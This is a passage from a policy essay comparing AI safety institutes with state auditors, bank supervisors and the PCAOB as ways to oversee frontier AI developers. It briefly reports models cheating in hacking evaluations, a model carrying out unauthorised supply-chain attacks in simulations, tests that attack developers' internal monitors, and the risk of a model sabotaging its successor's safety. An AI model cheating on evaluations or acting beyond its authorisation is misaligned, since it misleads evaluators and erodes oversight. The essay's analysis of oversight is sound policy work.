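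UK AISI can lose access if a developer chooses to withdraw it or if the developer's home government applies pressure. CAISI is less exposed to pressure from foreign governments, but it also depends on developers' consent.

Ball and Frazier argued in May that existing law probably doesn't let the president order companies to submit their models. The most likely basis for such an order is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry towards national defence. Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers share some safety test results, and Trump rescinded that order in 2025. One part of the act lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other orders, and another lets him support the production of critical materials. A third lets officials gather information from companies, but they usually use it to inspect companies' books and find weak points in supply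 chains. Ball and Frazier think none of these powers fits compulsory disclosure of a model well.

Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary testing window two or three weeks before each release. If CAISI found that a model could endanger critical infrastructure, it would alert the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. If CISA then judged a serious incident imminent, it could draw on an emergency fund to help potential targets find and fix their weaknesses. Ball and Frazier expect developers to agree, because a company that skipped the test would badly damage its reputation if its model were then used in an attack, and because cooperation might prevent a compulsory regime. These are good reasons for a large company with a reputation to protect, but they would matter less to a developer that expected bad results or was racing a competitor to release.

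### Measurements without a verdict

Even if developers always cooperated, the institutes would still mostly produce evaluations rather than audits, because there is no agreed standard for deciding, for example, whether taking over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts is too often. Goldman reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, told Fox Business in May that future models might be released only after they had "been proven safe", much like drugs. Drug regulators have trials with agreed endpoints, whereas UK AISI was still setting out in October which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how it would work with industry to develop them.

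The measurements are also too unstable for a simple threshold. Mythos Preview kept improving as the testers let it use more tokens, up to their limit of 100 million per attempt, and they expected it to improve further beyond that. A threshold would therefore have to specify a token budget as well as a score. In July the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it lacks, so someone has to read the records of what it did before trusting the score.

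The institutes also look mainly at models and much less at the companies that make them. CAISI's technical teams cover agent security, chemistry and biology, hacking, general capabilities and the use of AI in real settings, but none has the job of auditing a developer's governance. UK AISI has come somewhat closer by attacking the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own AI systems. This tests a company's safeguards as well as its model, but leaves out most of what a governance auditor would examine.

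Gary McGraw, who heads a non-profit that studies machine learning security, wants regulators to open frontier models to scrutiny. He told Goldman that his group had identified 23 security risks inside these models that only the vendors can currently manage. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist, told Goldman that models stay fragile however much anyone tests them, so the people who build products on them should plan for failure. Even a thorough model audit would not show that a hospital's or bank's own system was safe.

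An institute that finds a serious problem can tell the developer, inform the rest of government or publish its findings, but it can't order the developer to fix the problem. In September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. It was still up to OpenAI to decide what to do about the model. NIST's description of CAISI's agreements likewise refers to "voluntary product improvements".

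Other parts of government can have more leverage than the institutes. Ticong reports that Mythos 5 went only to selected American organisations after a US government review. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A duty to report incidents gives officials information after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't give CAISI a right to test models beforehand.

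### Would legal powers cost the institutes their access?

Congress may make CAISI harder to abolish by writing it into law. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this. The bill would also rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, though the administration has since chosen a different name. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte himself called "insufficient". The provisions Roll Call describes cover the centre's existence, money and staff. They don't include a power to demand models, so developers could refuse access as easily as they can now.

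A serious argument against giving institutes enforcement powers is that developers may show more to a scientific partner than to a body that can fine them. Germany now has to decide how much weight to give this argument. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a German AI Security Institute, modelled partly on the British one. LawAI (2026), a legal research organisation, explains in *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* that the institute is starting as a "virtual" body, using staff and facilities at two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which covers safety. By early August, the starting group was at work and exchanging technical knowledge with France, Britain and the EU's AI Office.

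Both host agencies enforce laws, and BNetzA recently became the centre of Germany's enforcement of the EU's AI Act. If a developer lent the new institute an unreleased model and the testers found signs that the company had broken the Act, BNetzA could, at least in theory, use that information to ask the European Commission to act against the developer. LawAI expects companies that foresee this to hold back. It also warns that the institute's unsettled mandate will put them off, because an institute that starts as a research partner might later become a regulator.

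Experience in Britain and the United States lends some support to this view. Companies have given unreleased models, some without safeguards, to institutes that can't punish them, and Anthropic shared details of its defences with people trying to break them. LawAI itself lists UK AISI's separation from regulation as one reason for the institute's success.

But UK AISI had no enforcement powers in September 2026 either, and it still lost access. A lack of powers may make developers more open once they have agreed to a test, but it gives them no reason to agree when they expect embarrassing results. No one has compared what developers reveal voluntarily with what they reveal when compelled. The European Commission's power to demand full access could eventually make that comparison possible.

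Germany might try to keep both advantages by separating the testers from the enforcers. LawAI suggests making the institute a company wholly owned by the federal government, which would also let it pay more than the civil service. The institute could then share only general findings with BSI and BNetzA and withhold confidential information about particular developers. This would protect the developers' trust, but the institute might know that one company's model was dangerous while the agencies with enforcement powers learned only that models of that kind can be dangerous.

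## State audit offices and bank supervisors as models

No statute protects UK AISI or CAISI, so a developer can turn either institute away and ministers can rewrite its tasks. Governments have worked on these problems for much longer in other fields. State audit offices, which check how governments spend money and run their programmes, have built up defences against political pressure. Bank supervisors have a legal right to see a bank's private records and can order it to change how it operates.

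### What keeps a state auditor independent

A state audit office criticises the government that pays for it, so its independence needs protection. The usual protections go back to *The Lima Declaration* (1977) of INTOSAI, the international association of state audit offices. The UN General Assembly has since recognised the declaration's principles. *What is SAI independence*, a guide from INTOSAI's development arm, IDI, explains what these principles mean in practice. The constitution should lay down the office's powers, at least in general terms. The office should choose its own audits, word its own reports, and be able to ask parliament directly for its budget.

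INTOSAI's 2007 *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* adds secure tenure and legal immunity for the people in charge, unrestricted access to information, and the freedom to decide what to publish and when. These are ideals, and the declaration says that no audit office met all of its detailed provisions, which INTOSAI wrote partly as illustrations.

An AI auditor with even half of these protections would differ a lot from today's institutes. It would choose which developers to examine and could publish an embarrassing finding about an American company without asking a minister first.

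Congress would now find it hard to give an executive agency that kind of protection. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that on 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is in a different position because it works for Congress.

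### Auditing the government's own AI

State audit offices already examine AI, mostly systems that governments use themselves. The Netherlands Court of Audit first had to write the criteria, because the Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms. Its *Understanding algorithms*, from January 2021, set out a framework that the office had developed with government organisations. The framework covers who is responsible for an algorithm, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as limits on who can log in, and it considers ethical questions in each of these areas.

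The office then applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations. It chose algorithms in current use, looking for a large effect on the public, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a mix of types and policy areas. Only three met all the basic requirements, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). One decided whether people were medically fit to drive, another matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and the third checked benefit payments.

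The failures were often basic. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in a system that forecast where crime was likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assessed passport photographs and could not itself verify that the assessments were correct.

The passport case shows how a state auditor can examine private technology. The auditor starts with the public body that uses the tool and asks what that body knows about it. But if the agency has no right to inspect its supplier's model, the auditor may learn little more than that nobody in government can check it.

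The Netherlands Court of Audit sent its report to both houses of parliament, and the minister responsible for digitisation promised to tackle the shortcomings. The police and the migration service were less receptive. The audit office called their response "particularly worrying" and said the responsible minister should ask them to address the risks, but it could not order the police to start checking for bias.

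A wider audit in 2024 suggested that the problems went well beyond nine algorithms. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), Dutch government bodies had used or tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half. Only 5 percent of the 433 appeared in the official register.

Other audit offices have written similar methods. Those of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK produced a joint guide to auditing machine-learning algorithms, and the GAO published an AI accountability framework in 2021, with questions on governance, data, performance and monitoring. Much of this would apply to a governance audit of a frontier developer. For example, an auditor could ask OpenAI, as it could ask a Dutch benefits office, whether anyone there knows who has access to the data. The methods would be less useful for testing a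 model's bioweapons capabilities, which requires weapons specialists and an agreed limit on what the model may reveal.

### When New York audited a regulator

New York City requires private audits of AI in one area, hiring. Its Local Law 144 makes employers that use automated hiring tools commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates about the tool, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025.

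State auditors reviewing New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. The sample was small and the 17 violations were only potential, but the gap between the two counts is hard to explain by chance.

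The city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. A regulator that mostly reads what companies publish will tend to miss those that publish nothing. California's and New York State's frontier AI laws also rely heavily on disclosure, so their enforcers could have the same trouble.

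The Comptroller has since audited how New York City governs its own AI. In the August 2026 audit, he objected to the city's reliance on agencies to self-report the tools they use, according to City & State New York (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that doesn't really address whether agencies leave some out.

### Could a state audit office examine OpenAI?

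State audit offices usually have authority over public bodies and public money, so they have little authority over private developers. A legislature could extend their mandate to cover AI. The AI auditor would then have secure tenure, its own budget and a reputation for criticising governments of every party, which a new agency would need years to acquire.

But the audit office would also have to hire AI engineers for work unlike most of what it does now, and it would still only make recommendations. The Dutch police could disregard a finding even though they are part of the state, and a private company racing a competitor would find that even easier. And if the audit office examined developers, no equally independent body would be left to judge how well the government was examining them.

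It makes more sense for state audit offices to audit the regulators and any oversight board that licenses private auditors. The New York audit showed how much the city agency was missing, which the agency had little reason to publicize itself. The FRONTIER Act would give the GAO a reporting duty. The European Court of Auditors already has authority over EU bodies and could examine the AI Office.

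However, an audit of a regulator comes late. New York's audit covered two years of enforcement and appeared five months after that period ended. In that time, frontier developers replaced their best models several times. Someone else has to watch the developers in real time, roughly as bank supervisors watch banks.

### How supervisors watch a bank

Bank regulation is the set of rules that banks must follow, and supervision is the work of examining each bank to check its condition and whether it obeys them. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) describes how American supervisors do this work.

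Every bank files a detailed financial report each quarter. Examiners also inspect each bank on site every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks, to check those reports and look for problems that don't show up in the figures. They read internal documents, review the bank's loans and question its managers.

The examiners then rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things it covers: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity, and sensitivity to market risk. Supervisors keep the rating confidential, but a bad one can raise what a bank pays for deposit insurance and hinder a merger or a new branch.

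When examiners find a problem, they can begin with an informal demand, such as a memorandum in which the bank commits to fix the problem. If they need something stronger, they can issue a cease-and-desist order, remove senior managers or terminate the bank's deposit insurance.

The biggest banks get much closer attention. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight most important banking groups, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The teams spend most of their time reading reports, some of which arrive daily and others weekly or monthly. They also meet people throughout the bank, from board members to specialists, and ask questions that standard forms rarely answer, such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

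### A supervisor for frontier developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, the legal scholar Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise AI companies much as they supervise banks. Under his proposal, a law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. This would give the AI supervisor leverage like that of a bank supervisor over a bank that needs a licence. Officials could then ask for regular reports, request more when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings.

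Wills suggests that AI supervisors might at first mostly pass good safety practices from one developer to another, rather than issue orders. If supervisors later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. This approach is attractive because a government wouldn't need to know today which rules AI will require in five years. But Wills acknowledges that developers may not know what they have to do to comply, and that officials with so much discretion can use it arbitrarily.

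Supervisors also examine the company as a whole, which avoids some of the difficulty of deciding what to regulate. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a single AI product may combine several models with other software and hardware, so rules for individual models can miss the source of the danger. Rules for particular uses, meanwhile, can burden the businesses that adopt AI.

The table matches the main tools of bank supervision with possible equivalents for a frontier developer. Most of the equivalents come from Wills and the LessWrong essay, but the AI rating is extrapolated from CAMELS.

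| Tool | In banking | For a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular reports | Quarterly accounts, plus daily or weekly risk reports from the largest banks | Test results, safety measures and data from the company's internal monitoring |
| Examination | Staff read loan files and question managers | Staff read the evidence behind a safety claim and repeat a surprising test |
| Dedicated team | 15 to 20 people for each of the largest banking groups | A permanent team for each frontier developer |
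| Confidential rating | CAMELS, from 1 to 5 | Scores for safeguards, security and management, for example |
| Informal demand | A written commitment to fix a weakness | A written commitment to close a gap in monitoring by a set date |
| Formal order | Cease-and-desist order, removal of managers, loss of deposit insurance | A delayed release, compulsory changes or loss of the licence to train |

*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes that supervisors see whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to rely on. That includes the written reasoning that models produce while solving a problem, logs of their outputs, and versions of the models without safeguards. The supervisors would mostly check whether the company manages its risks well, as bank supervisors do, and would run their own tests only when they had reason to doubt the company's.

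The essay's best argument is that developers concentrate their safety tests around a new model's release, although they may use the model internally for AI research long before then. During that period, the model might sabotage its successor's safety or be stolen. The Hugging Face break-in also began in a test environment, so an examiner who came only for product launches could have missed it.

The small number of frontier developers limits the cost of public supervision. The essay counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing levels, supervising six developers would take 90 to 120 people. That is about three times the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, but a small fraction of the Federal Reserve's more than 2,300 examiners. Banks commonly pay for their own supervision through fees.

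It is less certain that the team could work from a distance. The essay argues that AI supervisors, like many in finance, would rarely need desks at the company, except to examine a model's internals when copying the weights would be dangerous. But Columbia SIPA's *Supervision Matters* (2026), a summary of research on bank supervision, reports that on-site exams and physical proximity make examiners' ratings more informative.

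A harder problem is that AI has no agreed measures of risk comparable to those in finance, such as how much capital a bank holds against losses. The essay cites this as another reason to give supervisors discretion instead of fixed rules. That argument has some merit, but discretion would also make oversight depend heavily on who the supervisors were.

### The same bank under different examiners

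Agarwal and colleagues found an unusually good way to measure how much a bank's rating depends on who examines it. Many American banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and since the mid-1990s the two have taken turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. If federal examiners consistently gave the same banks worse ratings than state examiners did, the banks' finances couldn't explain the difference.

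Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, though both were supposed to apply identical rules. State examiners also gave more upgrades, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap appeared in all six components of the CAMELS rating but was largest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgment. Much of what an AI supervisor would have to judge is much more like management quality than like a capital ratio.

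The banks in the study were mostly small and had passed their previous examination with a rating of 1 or 2, so the result may not apply exactly to a very large bank or a frontier developer. But Agarwal and colleagues think the true gap is wider than they measured, because banks tidied up their books somewhat when a federal examination was coming. AI developers could do the same before an announced visit.

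The evidence suggests that tougher examiners are better, not simply too harsh. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and those failures cost more to clean up. Banks with a larger gap between their state and federal ratings were also more likely to fail later. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the rotation, because lenient states may differ from strict ones in other ways.

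*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) comes closer to showing cause and effect by using the same rotation during the 2008 financial crisis. Some banks happened to draw a stricter examiner early in the crisis, and supervisors continued to watch those banks more closely because they were too busy to reassess everyone. Those banks recognised more of their losses and paid smaller dividends. Their chance of failing was 3.2 percentage points higher, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4 percent, largely because supervisors closed weak banks that would otherwise have stayed open. The banks that failed did so about a year sooner and left the public insurance fund with smaller losses.

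But the more strictly supervised banks also lent less during the crisis, including in categories of loans with relatively low default rates. An AI supervisor would face a similar trade-off, because an examiner who delays dangerous models will probably also delay some harmless and useful ones.

Agarwal and colleagues tested several explanations for the state examiners' leniency. The largest factor was local unemployment, which suggests that state officials were more lenient with banks when the local economy was struggling. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

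The first explanation should worry anyone who wants a national government to supervise its own AI companies. The US government regards OpenAI and Anthropic as national assets in a race with China, and CAISI already has to defend their interests abroad. A public auditor can want a developer to do well even without taking its money. Both sets of bank examiners were public officials, yet one set was markedly more lenient.

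Sharing the work between agencies does not necessarily solve this. Before the rotation began, state and federal supervisors both oversaw these banks continuously. Agarwal and colleagues found that alternating between them made supervision more lenient than if the tougher examiner had taken part in every examination. Two AI agencies might do better to examine a developer together, or at least compare their ratings.

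It would also be hard to tell which agency was right. Researchers can check CAMELS ratings because banks fail fairly often, and Correia and colleagues found that the ratings strongly predict which banks will fail within a year. Ratings for catastrophic AI risk could be checked this way only if catastrophes happened. Supervisors would have to learn from smaller incidents and near misses, which may be a poor guide to the dangers they worry about most.

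### Thirty-one warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 now ranks as the third-largest bank failure in American history by nominal assets, according to *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026). The Federal Reserve had been supervising the bank and had seen many of its problems. In a review of its own conduct, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks.

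The review found that the bank's managers had failed to control their risks. It also found that supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and hadn't made it fix the weaknesses they did find quickly enough. For a time they rated its liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back, as strong. They began work on an enforcement action in August 2022 and hadn't finished it when the bank failed, according to a GAO review that *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* describes.

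People still disagree about why the supervisors were so slow. The 2023 review attributed the delay partly to a 2018 law that loosened the rules and to the Federal Reserve's shift towards a less assertive style. Michelle Bowman, who now runs supervision there, commissioned a new review from Starling, an outside consultancy, and that review did not blame the 2018 law. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), it found that supervisors knew or should have known about the weaknesses by March 2022, and it blamed unclear accountability and an awkward division of power between Washington and the regional Reserve Banks.

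The new review has its own credibility problem. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June, senators said Starling appeared to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who had designed the loosened rules when he held Bowman's job. According to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, Starling's first report also mostly reassessed three earlier government reviews and left new insights for later. But the two accounts agree that the supervisors had access to the bank, found serious weaknesses and had the power to act, and that the bank failed with those weaknesses unfixed.

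More access to AI developers wouldn't prevent a repeat of this. One remedy would be to attach a deadline and a consequence to each serious finding. For example, a developer that hadn't fixed a flaw in the security of its model weights within 60 days might automatically lose permission to start a larger training run. The supervisor would then have to justify leniency, rather than build a case for action.

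Bank supervisors must step in when a bank's capital falls too low, under a procedure called Prompt Corrective Action. The results have been mixed, and only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had been through the procedure first. Correia and colleagues think this may be because its formal requirements are so strict. A trigger that depends on one measurement can easily go off too late. Because AI supervisors would have less reliable measurements, they would need triggers based on things they can readily verify, such as whether a promised repair has happened.

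### Who checks the supervisor

Close supervision makes it easier for a company to win over its supervisors. They spend years with the company's staff, depend on them for information, and may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Wills thinks the risk is particularly serious where companies pay far more than the government does. The LessWrong essay quotes remedies he has collected from other industries, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before taking a job with a firm they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once.

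Outsiders have trouble telling whether such remedies work, because supervision is largely secret. Companies give supervisors sensitive information on the understanding that it will stay confidential. Bank supervisors also keep ratings secret because publishing a bad one could start a run on deposits. An AI developer has no depositors, so its supervisor could publish more of its conclusions, but would still have to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker.

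A state audit office can overcome some of this secrecy because it can read a supervisor's files and report to the legislature without publishing them. The GAO did this in 2019, when it examined how well the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, protected itself against capture by large banks. The title of its report said the agency "could better address" the risk.

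## How the US accounting board supervises private auditors, and what it has achieved

The Federal Reserve examines banks itself, but Congress left the auditing of listed companies to private firms and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee those firms. People who want private AI auditors but doubt that the auditors would stand up to their clients therefore often propose "a PCAOB for AI".

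In the early 2000s, Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed after accounting frauds that their auditors had failed to stop. Congress responded with the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which created the PCAOB to supervise auditors because the profession had failed to police itself.

### A private body with public powers

The PCAOB is legally a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, appoints the board's five members for five-year terms. They work full-time and may not share in an accounting firm's profits. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants, so the profession is always represented but cannot hold a majority.

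The board has power over auditors because no firm may audit a listed company without registering with it. More than 1,600 firms around the world have registered, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025). To register, a firm must agree to provide any documents and testimony the board requests. It must also list what each client pays it, separately for auditing and for other services, so the board can see which clients the firm depends on most for income.

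The board also writes the standards for auditing, quality control, ethics and independence. The Act dictates some of their content, including the rules that a firm must keep its working papers for at least seven years and that a second partner must approve every audit report. The board does not write the accounting rules that companies follow.

Inspectors check whether firms meet these standards. They visit a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years otherwise. The board can also investigate suspected violations, and a firm that refuses to cooperate can lose its registration and therefore all its work for listed companies. For a bad audit, the board can censure the firm, order more training or impose a fine. The 2002 Act capped fines on firms at $2 million per violation, or $15 million for conduct that was intentional, reckless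 or repeatedly negligent. The board can revoke a firm's registration over a bad audit, or bar an individual from working for registered firms, only if the conduct was of this more serious kind.

The SEC can overrule nearly all of this. It must approve the PCAOB's budget and rules, and it can raise, reduce or cancel any penalty. An appeal to the SEC normally suspends the penalty. Disciplinary hearings are private by default, so investors may not learn for some time that the board has punished an auditor.

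Most of the board's money comes from a levy on public companies and broker-dealers. Audit firms pay only the cost of processing their applications and annual reports. The board therefore doesn't depend on the firms it disciplines, and it doesn't have to ask Congress for money each year.

### One inspection, from file to report

Deloitte's 2025 inspection shows how the process works. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC are the Big Four accounting firms, which together audit companies worth about 80 percent of the American stock market. The inspectors chose 64 of Deloitte's finished audits. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors select some audits at random and others for their risk, and the firm has no influence over the choice. They then examine parts of each audit, usually the most complex or error-prone. At Deloitte, they examined revenue in 51 of the 64 audits.

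For each part, the inspectors read the working papers and interview the people who did the audit. If something looks wrong, they discuss it with the firm. If they are still unsatisfied, they send a comment form, which the firm can answer in writing. PCAOB staff then decide whether the problem belongs in the draft report. The firm has 30 days to contest the draft with the board, and another 30 days to ask the SEC to review the final version.

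The final report has four parts.

| Part | What it covers | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| I.A | Audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion | Yes, without the client's name |
| I.B | Other breaches of PCAOB standards and rules | Yes |
| I.C | Apparent breaches of the independence rules | Yes |
| II | Weaknesses in the firm's quality control | Only if the firm hasn't fixed them within 12 months |

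The PCAOB's report on Deloitte (2026) lists deficiencies in three of the 64 audits. It is dated 21 May, and the board published it on 13 August.

If a firm repairs its quality control to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report, Part II stays secret permanently. In March 2026, the PCAOB enforced this deadline by releasing more of an older report because the firm had not dealt with certain criticisms in time. But investors never learn about weaknesses that a firm repairs in time, however serious they were.

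The inspectors see only the auditor's records and what the company published. They have no direct access to the company's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether its accounts are wrong. A Part I.A finding means the auditor signed off without enough evidence, but the accounts may still be accurate. An AI oversight board with the same limits could discover that an auditor had skipped a test for bioweapons knowledge, but it couldn't run the test itself to see whether the model was dangerous.

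### When leniency pays

An auditor who challenges a client's figures may lose the client. An auditor who lets them pass keeps the fees but risks punishment. Leniency therefore pays unless

chance of inspection × penalty > value of keeping the client.

Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a client is worth $1 million to the auditor and that inspectors check one audit in ten. The penalty must then exceed $10 million for the expected loss to outweigh that gain. One in ten is probably close to the real average, since the board inspected 930 audits in 2024 and collects its levy from more than 8,400 companies, though risky audits are more likely to be inspected.

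Inspectors also miss some of the bad audits they open. If they catch only half, the chance of punishment falls to 5 percent, and the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter the firm. The largest fine in the 2002 Act, $15 million, would then have an expected cost of only $750,000, which is less than the client is worth. But if being caught also costs the firm $10 million in lawsuits and lost business, the total penalty is $25 million and its expected cost is $1.25 million, so the firm does better by being strict.

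Nathan Lundstrom, a former auditor, found that the board's published findings increase firms' exposure to litigation, according to the University of Kansas' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) cites research showing that after the board disciplined Deloitte, the firm had more trouble keeping clients and its fees grew more slowly. It also cites evidence that when the board acts against one office of a large firm, the firm's other offices improve their audits, and that small firms respond when the board punishes a local competitor.

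Liu and Matsuno add that an auditor has to think about later inspections too. Inspectors look harder at firms with recent deficiencies, so a firm that is caught once is more likely to be caught again. Liu and Matsuno propose a model to separate this fear of future scrutiny from the fear of the current inspection. In the model, the probability that the board reports a deficiency is

r = q × π,

where π is the probability that the audit is deficient, which falls when the auditor works harder, and q is the probability that inspectors detect and report a deficiency that exists. Their February 2026 paper is a proposal without estimates, but the equation is useful for reading the board's statistics.

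### Did inspections improve audits?

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed many things at once, including executives' responsibility for their companies' accounts, so simply comparing audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of inspections. The better studies rely on differences in when, or whether, auditors were inspected.

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, estimated the effect of public oversight by using differences in when it reached each company. The date depended on when the company's financial year ended, who audited it and when inspectors got to that auditor. They measured how strongly investors reacted to earnings news, because people who trust a figure should respond to it more. Investors reacted more strongly once the company's auditor was under public oversight, and trading in response to annual reports also increased. This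 is good evidence that oversight made investors trust the accounts more, but weaker evidence that the extra trust was justified.

The board is supposed to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments have barred its inspectors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared the auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which are formal doubts that a company will survive, and reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls more often. Their clients also manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups showed no observable difference before inspections began, and the effect appeared even in countries that had their own audit regulator.

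Countries that bar foreign inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits. More warnings don't always mean better audits, since an auditor who fears inspectors may issue some only for protection. But such warnings can't easily explain the fall in earnings manipulation. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) also found, in a sample from 55 countries, that inspected foreign auditors did better work for clients not listed in the United States. These clients wouldn't have benefited if the firms had only tidied the files that American inspectors might open.

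Oversight also drove weak auditors out. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients left the market after the Act. Those who left were worse than those who stayed, although this comparison is somewhat circular because it relied partly on the PCAOB's own rules and inspection reports. The departing auditors' clients were also more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from their next auditor, a result that avoids this circularity. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) concluded that inspections also prompted the remaining firms to fix their audits of internal controls.

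The studies used different methods, and all found that inspections helped. But none counted the frauds that inspections prevented, so they don't show whether the benefits exceed the cost.

### Why the latest results are hard to read

The most widely used measure of a firm's performance is the share of its inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency. The table gives the figures for the six largest firms, taken from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026).

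| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate was 12 percent in 2020 and more than doubled by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms do much worse, and the PCAOB put the rate across all inspected firms at 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that the rate for audits of brokerage firms was still 66 percent in 2025.

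Inspectors choose many audit files because they are risky, so the inspection results are not estimates of how many audits are bad overall. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, published by the audit profession's own association, the Center for Audit Quality, cautions that the results may not be comparable between firms or years.

In Liu and Matsuno's terms, the Big Four's rate could have fallen because their audits improved (a lower π) or because the board reported a smaller share of the problems (a lower q). EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, suspects that much of the fall came from the regulator. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14 to 17 percent if earlier trends had continued. The odds that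 random variation explains the drop from 20 to 8 percent are about 1 in 14,000.

Kramer also noticed that the four reports, which had all carried the same date a year earlier, were spread over nine weeks this time. EY's came last, and EY had improved most. He thinks the most likely explanation is that some firms persuaded the board, whose membership the SEC had largely replaced, to delete findings that the staff had proposed. One large law firm had told clients that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. Kramer admits that this is speculation. The law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret, which prevents him from checking and makes it hard for the board to show that he is wrong. An AI oversight board could avoid some of this suspicion by publishing how many findings it dropped after the auditor objected.

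### The case against the board

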